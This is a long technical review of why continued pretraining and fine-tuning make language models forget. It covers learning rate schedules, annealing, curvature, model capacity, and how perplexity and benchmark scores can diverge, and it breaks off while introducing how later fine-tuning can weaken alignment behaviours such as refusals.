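Many developers change the mixture of text during pretraining. According to Google's report on RecurrentGemma, a recurrent model that shares Gemma's training data, both models were trained first on a large general mixture and then on a smaller one of higher quality. A model released after such a phase has adapted most recently to the better text. Further training on ordinary web pages might therefore undo the effects of the final phase first, even if those pages are no worse than most of the model's earlier training text.

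This would help explain why SlimPajama lowered Gemma's average but not Pythia's. Pythia was trained on a single mixture from start to finish, so it had no gains from such a phase to lose. The explanation would also fit Gemma's large losses on science questions, since a mixture chosen for quality may well contain a lot of textbook-like material. In that case, lower-quality text and different text would be nearly the same thing, because text less like the high-quality mixture would also be less like what the tests measure.

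For Gemma this is a hypothesis, because Google has not published the contents of the final mixture and developers often lower the learning rate in the same phase. If Google did this, resuming training on web text at a high rate would reverse both changes, and either reversal could lower scores. In the C4 run, training the finished Llama 3 8B model on a small amount of ordinary web text lowered its score on one test by ten points. But that test depended on the model writing out its reasoning. On the plain version of ARC-Challenge, which is closer to how Bae and colleagues tested Gemma, the score fell by only 2.3 points.

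Researchers could test this directly by taking checkpoints of one model from before and after its final phase, training both on the same web text at the same low learning rate, and tracking their scores. If the web text undoes the effect of the final phase, the later checkpoint should end up scoring close to the earlier one. Google has released only the finished Gemma, so outsiders would have to run this test on another model.

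## Learning rate, training length and spare capacity

The tweet experiments showed that the same corpus can do little or great harm to the same model, depending on the learning rate. How much a model forgets depends on the text, how far training moves the weights, and how sensitive the loss on the original data is to that movement. A small model may also lack the capacity to fit both the original and new data.

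### Distance and curvature

For a well-trained model, most of the damage from a change $\delta$ in the weights comes from the curvature term in the expansion of the old loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate that term into two factors:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta^{\top}H\delta}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

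Here $\|\delta\|$ is the distance the weights move and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction they move. For example, a model with only two weights might have a curvature of 40 along the first and 0.4 along the second. The table gives the rise in this model's old loss, in nats, for moves of two lengths.

| Direction of the move | Length 0.1 | Length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the first weight (steep) | 0.200 | 0.800 |
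| Along the second weight (flat) | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Equally along both | 0.101 | 0.404 |

Doubling the length of a move quadruples the damage in every row. Direction matters even more in this example, because the longer move along the flat direction does only a twenty-fifth as much damage as the shorter move along the steep one. The new text largely determines the direction of the move during training, while the learning rate and the number of steps mostly determine its length.

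Watts and colleagues tested the approximation on models with 60 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on program code. It was accurate at low learning rates. At higher rates it usually overestimated the damage, and the error grew with longer pretraining. It is therefore more useful as a rough upper limit on forgetting than as a forecast.

### Re-warming on new and old text

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, studied how re-warming the learning rate affects a model that has finished pretraining. They continued training the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which had trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama. They re-warmed the learning rate to 0.00015, 0.0003 (the original peak) or 0.0006, then lowered it to a tenth of the new peak.

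Higher peak learning rates led to lower final loss on SlimPajama but higher final loss on the Pile. The length of the warm-up had little effect. Starting at the full rate caused a brief spike in loss, but after 50 billion tokens that run's loss matched that of runs that had warmed up gradually. A run at a constant rate did best on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens and then fell behind. It led early partly because the re-warmed runs were still at about two-thirds of their peak rate at that point.

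As a control, Gupta and colleagues re-warmed the same model and trained it on another 50 billion tokens of the Pile, its original dataset. The model's loss on the Pile rose much as it had at the start of training on SlimPajama, so the higher learning rate was enough to cause the initial increase.

Tissue and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss surface to a playground slide with raised sides. Training moves the weights down the slide, while each update throws them from side to side. At a high learning rate they swing high up the sides, which raises the loss, and annealing lets them settle towards the middle. Re-warming starts the swinging again, whatever text the model is trained on.

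If this explanation is right, the rise in loss should disappear when the learning rate comes down. Tissue and colleagues fitted their formula to runs without re-warming, and it still predicted the loss when the learning rate was raised and lowered several times on unchanged data. Gupta and colleagues, however, concluded that their models could not recover from re-warming on the Pile. But if their control run followed the same 240-billion-token schedule as the main runs, its learning rate was still above 90% of the peak when it stopped, which was too early for the loss to recover.

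Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, extended the work to complete schedules, a second language and a larger model. They pretrained two models, with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They then trained both on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama and, in a separate run, trained the smaller one on 200 billion tokens of German web pages. In each case the learning rate returned to its original peak and fell to a tenth of that peak by the end. The table gives the final losses in nats, alongside those of models trained only on the new corpus.

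| Model and new corpus | Pile loss before | Pile loss after | Pile loss, new corpus only | New-corpus loss after | New-corpus loss, new corpus only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M, SlimPajama | 2.17 | 2.44 | 2.51 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 405M, German | 2.17 | 3.56 | 3.97 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 10B, SlimPajama | 1.75 | 1.98 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

The two smaller runs used the same peak learning rate, but loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 nats after training on SlimPajama and by 1.39 nats after training on German. The German run was shorter, so the data must account for nearly all of the difference. In both runs, the increase was almost four-fifths of the gap between the model's starting Pile loss and that of a model never trained on the Pile. For the larger model, the increase was about 70% of the gap.

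Another run suggests that re-warming the learning rate did no lasting damage. When half of the second-stage text came from the Pile, the smaller model finished with a Pile loss of 2.16, no worse than before. The learning rate therefore seems to explain much of the early rise in Pile loss, while the change of text explains most of the rise that remains after annealing.

In experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues, keeping the learning rate at its final low value of 0.00003 throughout caused the least forgetting of the Pile. It also limited what the model learned from the new text, especially the German text. All the models whose learning rate was raised again and then decayed reached clearly lower losses on the new text.

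Gemma's extra stage of training on SlimPajama raised its loss on that same corpus, which does not fit this account well. If the learning rate fell at the end of the stage, as it did in the earlier runs, most of that rise should have disappeared. The extra stage was only a quarter as long as the run before it, but the released Gemma had reached a lower loss in a stage of the same length, and nobody has explained the difference.

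### Checkpoints from before full annealing

If annealing ties a model to its old corpus, a checkpoint from before annealing should be a better starting point for new text. Gupta and colleagues tried two earlier checkpoints of Pythia and found no benefit. But those checkpoints had seen less text, and the reduced training could have offset any advantage from a higher learning rate.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues directly varied how much checkpoints were annealed, describing each by the ratio of its final learning rate to its peak rate, which they call its loss potential. Less annealed checkpoints, which have a higher ratio, reached a lower loss on the new corpus, both when continued pretraining began at the checkpoint's own final rate and when every run re-warmed to the same rate. The second result matters more because in the first set-up the less annealed checkpoints also trained at higher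 rates on the new text.

In Wang and colleagues' formula, annealing usually lowers the loss on new text more when it happens during training on that text. A fully annealed checkpoint has already used most of this improvement on the old corpus, so they recommend that developers release a less annealed version alongside the finished model. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek had already trained an unannealed checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens to improve its programming, and the model kept most of its general language ability.

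Curvature provides a second explanation. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the bottom of the valley and $h$ is the curvature. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $x$ to

$$x - \eta h x = (1-\eta h)\,x$$

If the curvature $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step lands further from the bottom of the valley than the last, so the weights cannot stay there. Lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the limit on curvature from 200 to 2,000. Annealing therefore lets a model settle into narrower valleys than it could at a higher rate, and a later change to the weights then does more damage. The optimisers used to train language models rescale each step, so these exact limits don't apply to them, but the tendency appears to be similar.

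Watts and colleagues measured the effect in 60-million-parameter models that they trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. Annealing the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best balance of learning and forgetting after it. A higher peak learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting, even when it made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning. A high rate in pretraining thus protects the model against later changes, while a high rate in continued training makes those changes larger.

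Wang and colleagues calculate that someone who cares mainly about the old corpus should start from a more annealed checkpoint. But their formula has no term for curvature, so it would not account for the protection that Watts and colleagues found.

### Longer pretraining and greater sensitivity

The length of pretraining can have a similar effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned published checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-1B, an open model. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training assistants, and chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint.

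The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning, though, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one, scoring up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on ARC. Its performance matched that of a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, although the losses were small.

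The result varied with the task and the model. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its performance on that task, while its PIQA score fell. No such reversal appeared in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training. Given Watts and colleagues' findings on annealing, the learning rate schedule may have caused some of the added fragility.

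To remove this complication, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of C4, annealing the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. As pretraining got longer, perplexity after the noise first fell, because the gain from more training was larger than the added sensitivity, and then rose once the sensitivity outweighed the gain. With more noise, the rise began after fewer pretraining tokens.

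Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each new task helped in some cases, because a more sensitive model can sometimes learn the task with smaller updates. But in four of six tasks, perplexity on C4 still rose once pretraining was long enough. In two tasks, performance on the new task itself eventually got worse.

They explain the trend with a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$-th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, then learning that feature changes the error of the noisy network by at least

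$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$, but noise can then disturb that feature, which adds an error of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. With $2d\gamma^2 = 0.2$, learning a feature of strength 0.5 can reduce the disturbed network's error by up to 0.15, while learning one of strength 0.1 increases it by at least 0.01. Only weak features remain to be learned late in training, so further learning improves the undisturbed network but harms the disturbed one.

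This growing sensitivity is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that the shift in old loss barely depends on the starting checkpoint. In their additive formula, a well-trained model forgets more only because it has less general progress left to make. But the damage from random noise also grew, even though noise teaches a model nothing. The formula may hold only over a moderate range of pretraining lengths.

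### Small models close to their capacity

Marek and colleagues give a different reason why long pretraining leads to forgetting. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which comes to 1.5 to 3 megabytes for their model with 6 million parameters. A model that has filled this space must overwrite something old to store something new.

One version of the model had 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter (about 120 million tokens), and another had 17,000 (about 100 billion). Both then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text that resembled their earlier training data. The version with less pretraining improved on Spanish without getting worse on English, while the one with more could improve on one language only by getting worse at the other.

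In a larger comparison, researchers pretrained models on English, then trained each one on Spanish until it reached a fixed loss or had gone through the data 100 times. Every model reached the target with a weak penalty but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting but kept the small or heavily trained models from reaching the target. Among models that began with the same English loss, the larger ones forgot less. The same was true of models that moved from educational web pages to mathematics, with or without the penalty.

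Model size had a much weaker effect in other experiments. In the runs by Ibrahim and colleagues, forgetting fell only from 0.27 to 0.23 nats with a model about 24 times larger, and the shift measured by Wang and colleagues did not change with size. These results are not fully comparable with those of Marek and colleagues, who stopped each model at the same loss on the new text, which a larger model can reach with less training. The other two groups gave every model the same amount of new text. Extra capacity probably also matters less for models that already have plenty to spare.

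Tokens per parameter is only a rough guide to how much spare capacity a model has. Gemma 2B had trained on about 1,500 tokens per non-embedding parameter, and its scores fell with further training on SlimPajama. The finished TinyLlama had trained on about 3,000, yet most of its scores rose with further training on educational text. Marek and colleagues acknowledge that they used model size and pretraining loss as proxies for capacity and did not measure the stored information directly.

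They also pretrained 6-million-parameter models at several learning rates until each had an English loss of 3.2 nats, then trained them on Spanish at several rates until each reached the same Spanish loss. A higher rate in English pretraining and a lower rate in Spanish training both reduced forgetting, in agreement with Watts and colleagues.

Lowering the second learning rate eventually stopped helping. At low rates, the number of steps times the learning rate was constant, so halving the rate doubled the number of steps and produced an equally good model. This would be expected if large updates also move the weights in directions that don't help the model learn the new text. Once updates are small enough to follow a smooth path, making them smaller only increases the number of steps needed to cover the same distance.

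### Sensitivity or lack of capacity

Both explanations predict that longer pretraining increases forgetting and that small models forget more, so neither observation distinguishes between them. Adding random noise to the weights, or quantising them (rounding them to fewer digits to save memory), is a better test because it gives the model nothing new to store. Springer and colleagues found that noise did more damage after longer pretraining, and Watts and colleagues found the same for both noise and quantisation to 4 bits. Sensitivity must therefore be part of the answer, although a model with little spare capacity might be sensitive because each weight matters more.

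A stronger test compares models of equal size and equal pretraining loss that differ in curvature. Watts and colleagues trained such models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much, but takes roughly twice the usual compute.

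One experiment compared 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, with and without sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). After fine-tuning to the same loss on code, loss on text like the pretraining data had risen by about 0.5 nats for the standard models and 0.1 for the SAM models. SAM also reduced forgetting when the two methods started from the same pretraining loss. If the standard models had forgotten because they lacked spare capacity, SAM models of the same size and pretraining loss should have forgotten about as much. Most of the damage in this experiment therefore came from sensitivity to parameter changes.

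SAM also helped a larger model. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, using either SAM or the standard recipe. The SAM version had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2. After fine-tuning, however, its score fell 31% less than the standard version's with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with an instruction dataset. Its score also fell 40% less after quantisation to 4 bits. The paper is inconsistent about a fourth dataset, on music, reporting an improvement in the results section but none in the conclusion.

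These results don't rule out a capacity limit in more extreme cases. The small models were fine-tuned on at most 10 million tokens, which may not have required much new storage, and they had seen far fewer tokens per parameter than Marek and colleagues' fullest model. That model still lost English as it gained Spanish, despite a penalty that should have prevented most unnecessary changes. The clearest sign that it lacked capacity is that it had difficulty with the two languages even when trained on both together, which involves no forgetting.

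A single experiment could combine the two lines of work. Researchers could pretrain the 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with SAM, match its English loss to the standard version's, and then train both on Spanish at a very low learning rate with the same penalty. If the SAM version learned Spanish while keeping its English, sensitivity would have been the main obstacle. If both versions still lost English as they learned Spanish, the cause would be capacity, and only a larger model would help.

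## Why perplexity and benchmark scores can move in opposite directions

Perplexity and benchmark accuracy can diverge, as they did for Gemma after its training on SlimPajama, because they weight tokens differently. A few-shot test also requires the model to work out a task from the examples in a prompt, a skill that ordinary text exercises much less.

### What each measure counts

Perplexity gives every token equal weight. Many tokens are punctuation, common words or the endings of words already begun, and a model can get better at predicting these just by learning a corpus's style. The score on a multiple-choice question depends only on the few tokens that make up its candidate answers.

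In a hypothetical test text, 99% of the tokens are ordinary and 1% state the kind of facts a benchmark covers. Continued pretraining teaches the model the text's style but slightly weakens its recall of those facts.

| Tokens | Share of text | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| Factual | 1% | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| All | 100% | 2.39 | 2.29 |

The extra training improves perplexity from 10.9 to 9.9, but it can also make the model get a benchmark question wrong. For example, when asked which of the listed metals conducts electricity best, the model at first gives the right answer, "copper", a probability of 0.30 and "iron" 0.25. After the extra training, it gives them 0.20 and 0.22, so it answers "iron". Average loss would still improve if the damage were far worse, because the loss on factual tokens would have to rise by 9.9 nats, a roughly 20,000-fold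 fall in probability, to cancel the gain from predicting style better.

Loss and accuracy can diverge even on the answer tokens alone, because loss also depends on confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a simplified case in which a model answers two-way questions, always with the same confidence $c$, and is right a share $a$ of the time. Its loss is

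$$L = -a\ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A model that is right 90% of the time and always 99% confident has an average loss of 0.47. One that is right only 85% of the time, with 85% confidence, has a lower average loss of 0.42, because each of its mistakes adds 1.9 nats to the total loss instead of 4.6. Someone choosing between them by perplexity would pick the less accurate model. Veličković and colleagues tracked many checkpoints of a language model as it learned a simple task, and they name distribution shift as a key reason why choosing by perplexity led to the wrong checkpoint.

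They also tested Gemma 3 4B on copying long strings of zeros, and the same strings with a 1 at the end. As the strings got longer, the average losses on the two kinds of string converged, but the model became less likely to reproduce the final 1. The results for Gemma were noisy, but a small model trained only to copy showed the same pattern clearly.

### When equal loss stops meaning equal ability

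Perplexity is a good guide to ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data to the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, training settings, architecture or tokeniser. Continued pretraining on a new corpus changes the data, so this result no longer applies.

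An older experiment from the Korean company Naver shows how much the corpus can matter. In *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch for the same number of steps, each on a different part of a Korean corpus. They measured perplexity using the same test set and vocabulary for every model. The table shows perplexity and the scores on two tasks, first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with 70. One task is judging whether a film review is positive, scored by percentage accuracy. The other is sorting headlines into seven topics, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. Always giving the most common answer would score 50.4 on reviews and 8.3 on headlines.

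| Training text | Perplexity | Film reviews | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 152 | 75.3 → 83.5 | 49.3 → 60.7 |
| Online communities | 171 | 69.4 → 57.8 | 38.1 → 11.0 |
| Question-and-answer site | 188 | 65.4 → 54.7 | 36.1 → 9.2 |
| Five public datasets | 226 | 72.5 → 69.9 | 35.3 → 43.3 |
| News | 235 | 55.0 → 50.7 | 48.0 → 14.4 |

The community model had the second-lowest perplexity of the models trained on one source, but adding 70 examples to its prompt lowered its headline score from 38.1 to 11.0. It evidently had some grasp of the topics but could not use the examples. The model trained on the public datasets had a much higher perplexity but benefited from the headline examples. When Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the tasks, their scores differed much less, which also suggests that the weaker models mainly lacked the ability to learn from a prompt.

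Variety in the training text seems to help a model learn to use examples in its prompt. The question-and-answer model and one trained on encyclopedias both did poorly with examples, but a model trained on both sources scored 42.8 on the headline task. Within a single training run on the full corpus, perplexity and few-shot scores improved together. These models had no earlier training to forget, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn to predict text well from a corpus without learning to use examples.

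More recent work finds a loose relationship between perplexity and benchmark accuracy. *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) compares models trained on augmented text with matched models trained on the ordinary version. Improvements in perplexity correlated with improvements in average accuracy on seven tasks at 0.38 for one kind of augmentation and 0.30 for the other, so they accounted for about 14% and 9% of the variation in accuracy gains. Some models improved on one measure and got worse on the other. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar mismatch after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. In three of its five groups of models, a model with lower pretraining loss sometimes had lower accuracy than one with higher loss.

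Models with lower loss still tend to score higher on benchmarks. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained with augmented data beat the baseline's mean accuracy of 41.0%. But ranking the models by loss gave a slightly different order than ranking them by accuracy. At 150 million parameters, five of the ten benchmarks originally chosen could not distinguish between the models. Loss is therefore more useful for detecting broad improvement than for ranking models that perform similarly.

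The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method for reducing forgetting on Qwen models and Nvidia's Nemotron models. They had the pretraining data for Nemotron but not for Qwen, so they used the Nemotron data for both. On Qwen, the method's advantage was smaller in test scores than in loss. They suspect that loss on the Nemotron data tracked Qwen's abilities less closely.

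### Loss of in-context learning

Continued pretraining can improve a model's perplexity while damaging its in-context learning, which is the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025), Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe trained several English-centred models for 10,000 steps on Basque text, either alone or mixed with 20% English text. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions in Basque, where guessing scores about 25.6%.

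They also built a test without words to measure in-context learning separately from knowledge of Basque. Each prompt gives a few short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list, such as the largest number. The model has to infer the rule and apply it to a new list.

| Model and further training | Basque perplexity | Basque questions | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, as released | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
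| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0 | 39.6 |
| Llama 2 13B, as released | 13.66 | 29.5 | 49.2 |
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5 | 47.8 |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 2.18 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Basque and English | 1.73 | 55.8 | 42.0 |
| Basque only | 1.82 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

The comparison is cleanest for the 13-billion-parameter model. Leaving English out of the continued pretraining data improved its Basque perplexity very slightly, but lowered its score by 7.3 points on the Basque questions and 18.4 points on the pattern test. Compared with the released model, the model trained on Basque alone had about four-fifths lower perplexity but scored 40% lower on the pattern test.

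When the smaller Llama 2 was trained on Basque alone, its score on the pattern test fell close to zero within the first few steps, then recovered slowly to 20.1. Its weights moved further in the first ten steps than during the entire run that mixed Basque and English. Yet the gap in accuracy on Basque questions appeared only after about 3,000 steps, when the model trained on both languages suddenly improved and the Basque-only model did not. Including English in only the first 1,000 steps worked about as well as including it throughout, with scores of 35.1 on the Basque questions and 42.9 on the pattern test.

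Elhady and colleagues conclude that the early loss of in-context learning kept the model from doing well on Basque questions later. This can't be the whole explanation, because the LoRA run preserved most of the pattern score but answered only 28.0% of Basque questions correctly. Its Basque perplexity nearly matched that of the other runs, so perplexity again didn't reveal the problem. The model could still follow examples and predict Basque text, but apparently it had not learned what the questions asked about.

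A lower learning rate did not solve the problem either. At a tenth of the usual rate, the Basque-only model kept a pattern score of 29.4, but its Basque perplexity fell only to 8.29 and its accuracy on Basque questions did not improve.

Leaving out English was not always harmful. Llama 3.1 already predicted Basque well, so the new text was less of a shift, and training on Basque alone lowered its score by only about a point on either test. Nor did including English always protect in-context learning, since the smaller Llama 2's pattern score still fell from 44.7 to 32.6 when Elhady and colleagues trained it on Arabic and English.

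Scores on two tests in the same language can also move in opposite directions. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages*, Nag, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on at most 30,000 sentences of Urdu. Its translations from Urdu into English improved from 42.2 to 45.5 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, but its score on a set of questions with English answers fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Nag and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some English, or that answers of one or two words are more fragile than longer ones. The second explanation is more convincing, because the better translations are evidence against a general loss of English, and one wrong word barely affects the score of a translated sentence but can reduce the score of a short answer to zero.

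### Lost ability and hidden ability

A model that stops giving correct answers may still have the knowledge needed to give them. In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan explained some forgetting in language models through "implicit inference", and later work credits them with showing that a different prompt can restore abilities that fine-tuning had apparently removed.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied how this happens with facts. They recorded which facts from a public collection OLMo 2 1B knew, then fine-tuned it on documents about invented people. None of the new answers began with the same token as the answer to an old fact. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, then recovered as it learned them. No old fact appeared in the training data, so the recovery could only have come from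 knowledge that the weights still held. After the recovery, recall of the old facts declined slowly.

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to similarities between prompts that ask for facts. Because of these similarities, early updates push the model's internal representations of all facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, the model gives "Paris" a raw score of 5, "Rome" 3 and "Boston" 4, and that Boston is among the new answers. If training adds 2 to every new answer, Boston rises to 6 and becomes the model's reply. Paris still scores higher than Rome, so the model would still correctly answer a multiple-choice question with only those two options. The slow decline occurs because each new fact also disturbs individual old facts in its own way, and these small changes accumulate.

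To test the explanation, the researchers subtracted the single largest component of the total change in each weight matrix. This component should contain most of the common push. Subtracting it largely removed the collapse, whereas subtracting a random component of the same size made no difference. When they fine-tuned the model on real products and their manufacturers instead, the model never recovered the old facts during training, but the subtraction restored most of them. A model may therefore still have the knowledge even if its score stays low. However, they tested only one pretrained model and chose the new facts to make the effect visible.

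A model can retain an ability it no longer shows, but further training can erode it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small Transformer on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps of English-only training. If they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the model recovered it immediately. After about 100 steps, its internal representations of French sentences began to deteriorate, and it relearned the language much less readily.

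They attribute the two stages to two kinds of movement in the weights. A steady push moves a weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at each step, so it travels a distance of $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. Random fluctuations partly cancel and carry it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $d$ is therefore

$$t_{\text{push}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}$$

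If the average gradient suppresses a behaviour and gradient noise erodes the representations behind it, cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take three times as long and erosion nine times as long. Luo and colleagues confirmed this scaling in models trained on an artificial grammar. A low learning rate would therefore help more to preserve a suppressed ability than to prevent its suppression.

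The later training text in these experiments was a narrower selection of the original text and contained nothing new to learn, so continued pretraining on a new corpus may behave differently. In two Qwen coding models, the separation between the stages appeared only in some cases.

### Checking a lower score

The easiest check is to change the prompt format. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, Shin and Kim (2026) fine-tuned models from two families on questions and answers they had generated from Korean conference speech. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.1 points when they tested every model as a plain text completer, but by only 1.6 points when they used the format that suited each model best. Fine-tuning had adapted the models to a chat format, so about half of the apparent damage came from the mismatch with the plain-text prompt.

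If a new format restores a score, the model still had the ability, and this may be true even when several formats fail, because another one might work. Choosing the best of many formats on the test questions themselves inflates the model's score, because some formats score well by luck. It is safer to choose the format on separate questions. Anyone who has to use the model in the fixed format still faces the full 3.1-point drop.

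Brief retraining on old material is a stronger test of whether a model has kept what it learned. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on 20,000 new people, and accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They took copies of the model at various points, trained each copy for one pass over half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of fine-tuning.

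The test works because the two halves concern different facts. Learning one invented person's birthday does not reveal another's, so the retraining could only have restored the model's way of answering. This reasoning is weaker for general skills, because a model that practises arithmetic or pattern problems may be relearning the skill. A fair test would give the same practice to a similar model that never had the skill and compare how quickly the two improve. Failure to recover is also ambiguous, because the retraining can itself lower scores, as it may have done for Llama 3 8B after the junk tweets.

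The probabilities of individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. One useful measure is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the best wrong one. In the example about metals, the margin falls from $\ln(0.30/0.25) = 0.18$ to $\ln(0.20/0.22) = -0.10$, so the model has become worse at telling the two answers apart. If the probabilities had instead fallen to 0.030 and 0.025, the margin would still be 0.18. The model would only have become less likely to give an answer at that point, which is a problem of format.

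Elhady and colleagues made a similar comparison for Llama 2 7B and found signs of both problems. When the training data included no English, the perplexity of both right and wrong answers jumped in the first few steps, and the gap between them stayed much smaller than in the run that mixed in English. These changes appeared long before the difference in accuracy. We can't tell from them whether the model still has the knowledge, because a shift like the one Palit and colleagues found would also reduce the gap if it favoured a wrong option.

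Measuring small changes also requires repeated runs with different random seeds, which control things like the order of the training examples. Shin and Kim trained with two seeds and found a median spread of 0.46 points between runs, though two seeds give only a rough estimate. The 1.6-point drop is more than three times that spread, and only 9 of 96 combinations of model and task scored above the original model, so fine-tuning very probably did lower accuracy. They also compared two versions of their training data and found a difference of 0.51 points, which is about the size of the spread and was not statistically significant.

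Seeds do not capture the luck of which questions a test contains. Since both models answer the same questions, the useful counts are the questions that changed. If $b$ of $n$ questions went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the drop and its standard error are approximately

$$\text{drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If a model loses 60 correct answers and gains 40 on a 1,000-question test after continued pretraining, its score drops 2.0 points, with a standard error of 1.0. If it loses 210 and gains 190, the drop is the same but the standard error is 2.0, so the result could easily be chance. Published averages rarely include these counts, but anyone who has both models' answers can compute them. A drop that holds up across seeds and questions is real, but it may still come from the prompt format or from the model failing to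 show knowledge it still has. Only the other checks can detect these causes.

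## Fine-tuning that weakens instruction-following, refusals and other skills

Most of the skills discussed so far came from pretraining. An assistant learns others, such as following instructions, keeping to a chat format and refusing harmful requests, in a much shorter stage afterwards that developers often call alignment. Later training can weaken these skills even when the new data contains nothing objectionable.

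### Why behaviour learned last is exposed

Alignment is vulnerable to fine-tuning partly because the model learned it from relatively little data, and partly because later datasets seldom contain examples of it. Almost any English text reinforces grammar and common facts. But company reports contain no user requests, and mathematics problems contain no refusals, so training on them does not correct a drift away from those behaviours.

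Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, built a theory on the difference in data volume. They treat a language model as a program that compresses text, which is equivalent to predicting it. They then ask what happens to a model of two datasets, a large one for pretraining and a small one for alignment, when a third dataset disturbs it. Under their assumptions, the damage to each dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

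$$|\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |\mathcal{D}_{\text{align}}|\;\Delta_{\text{align}}$$

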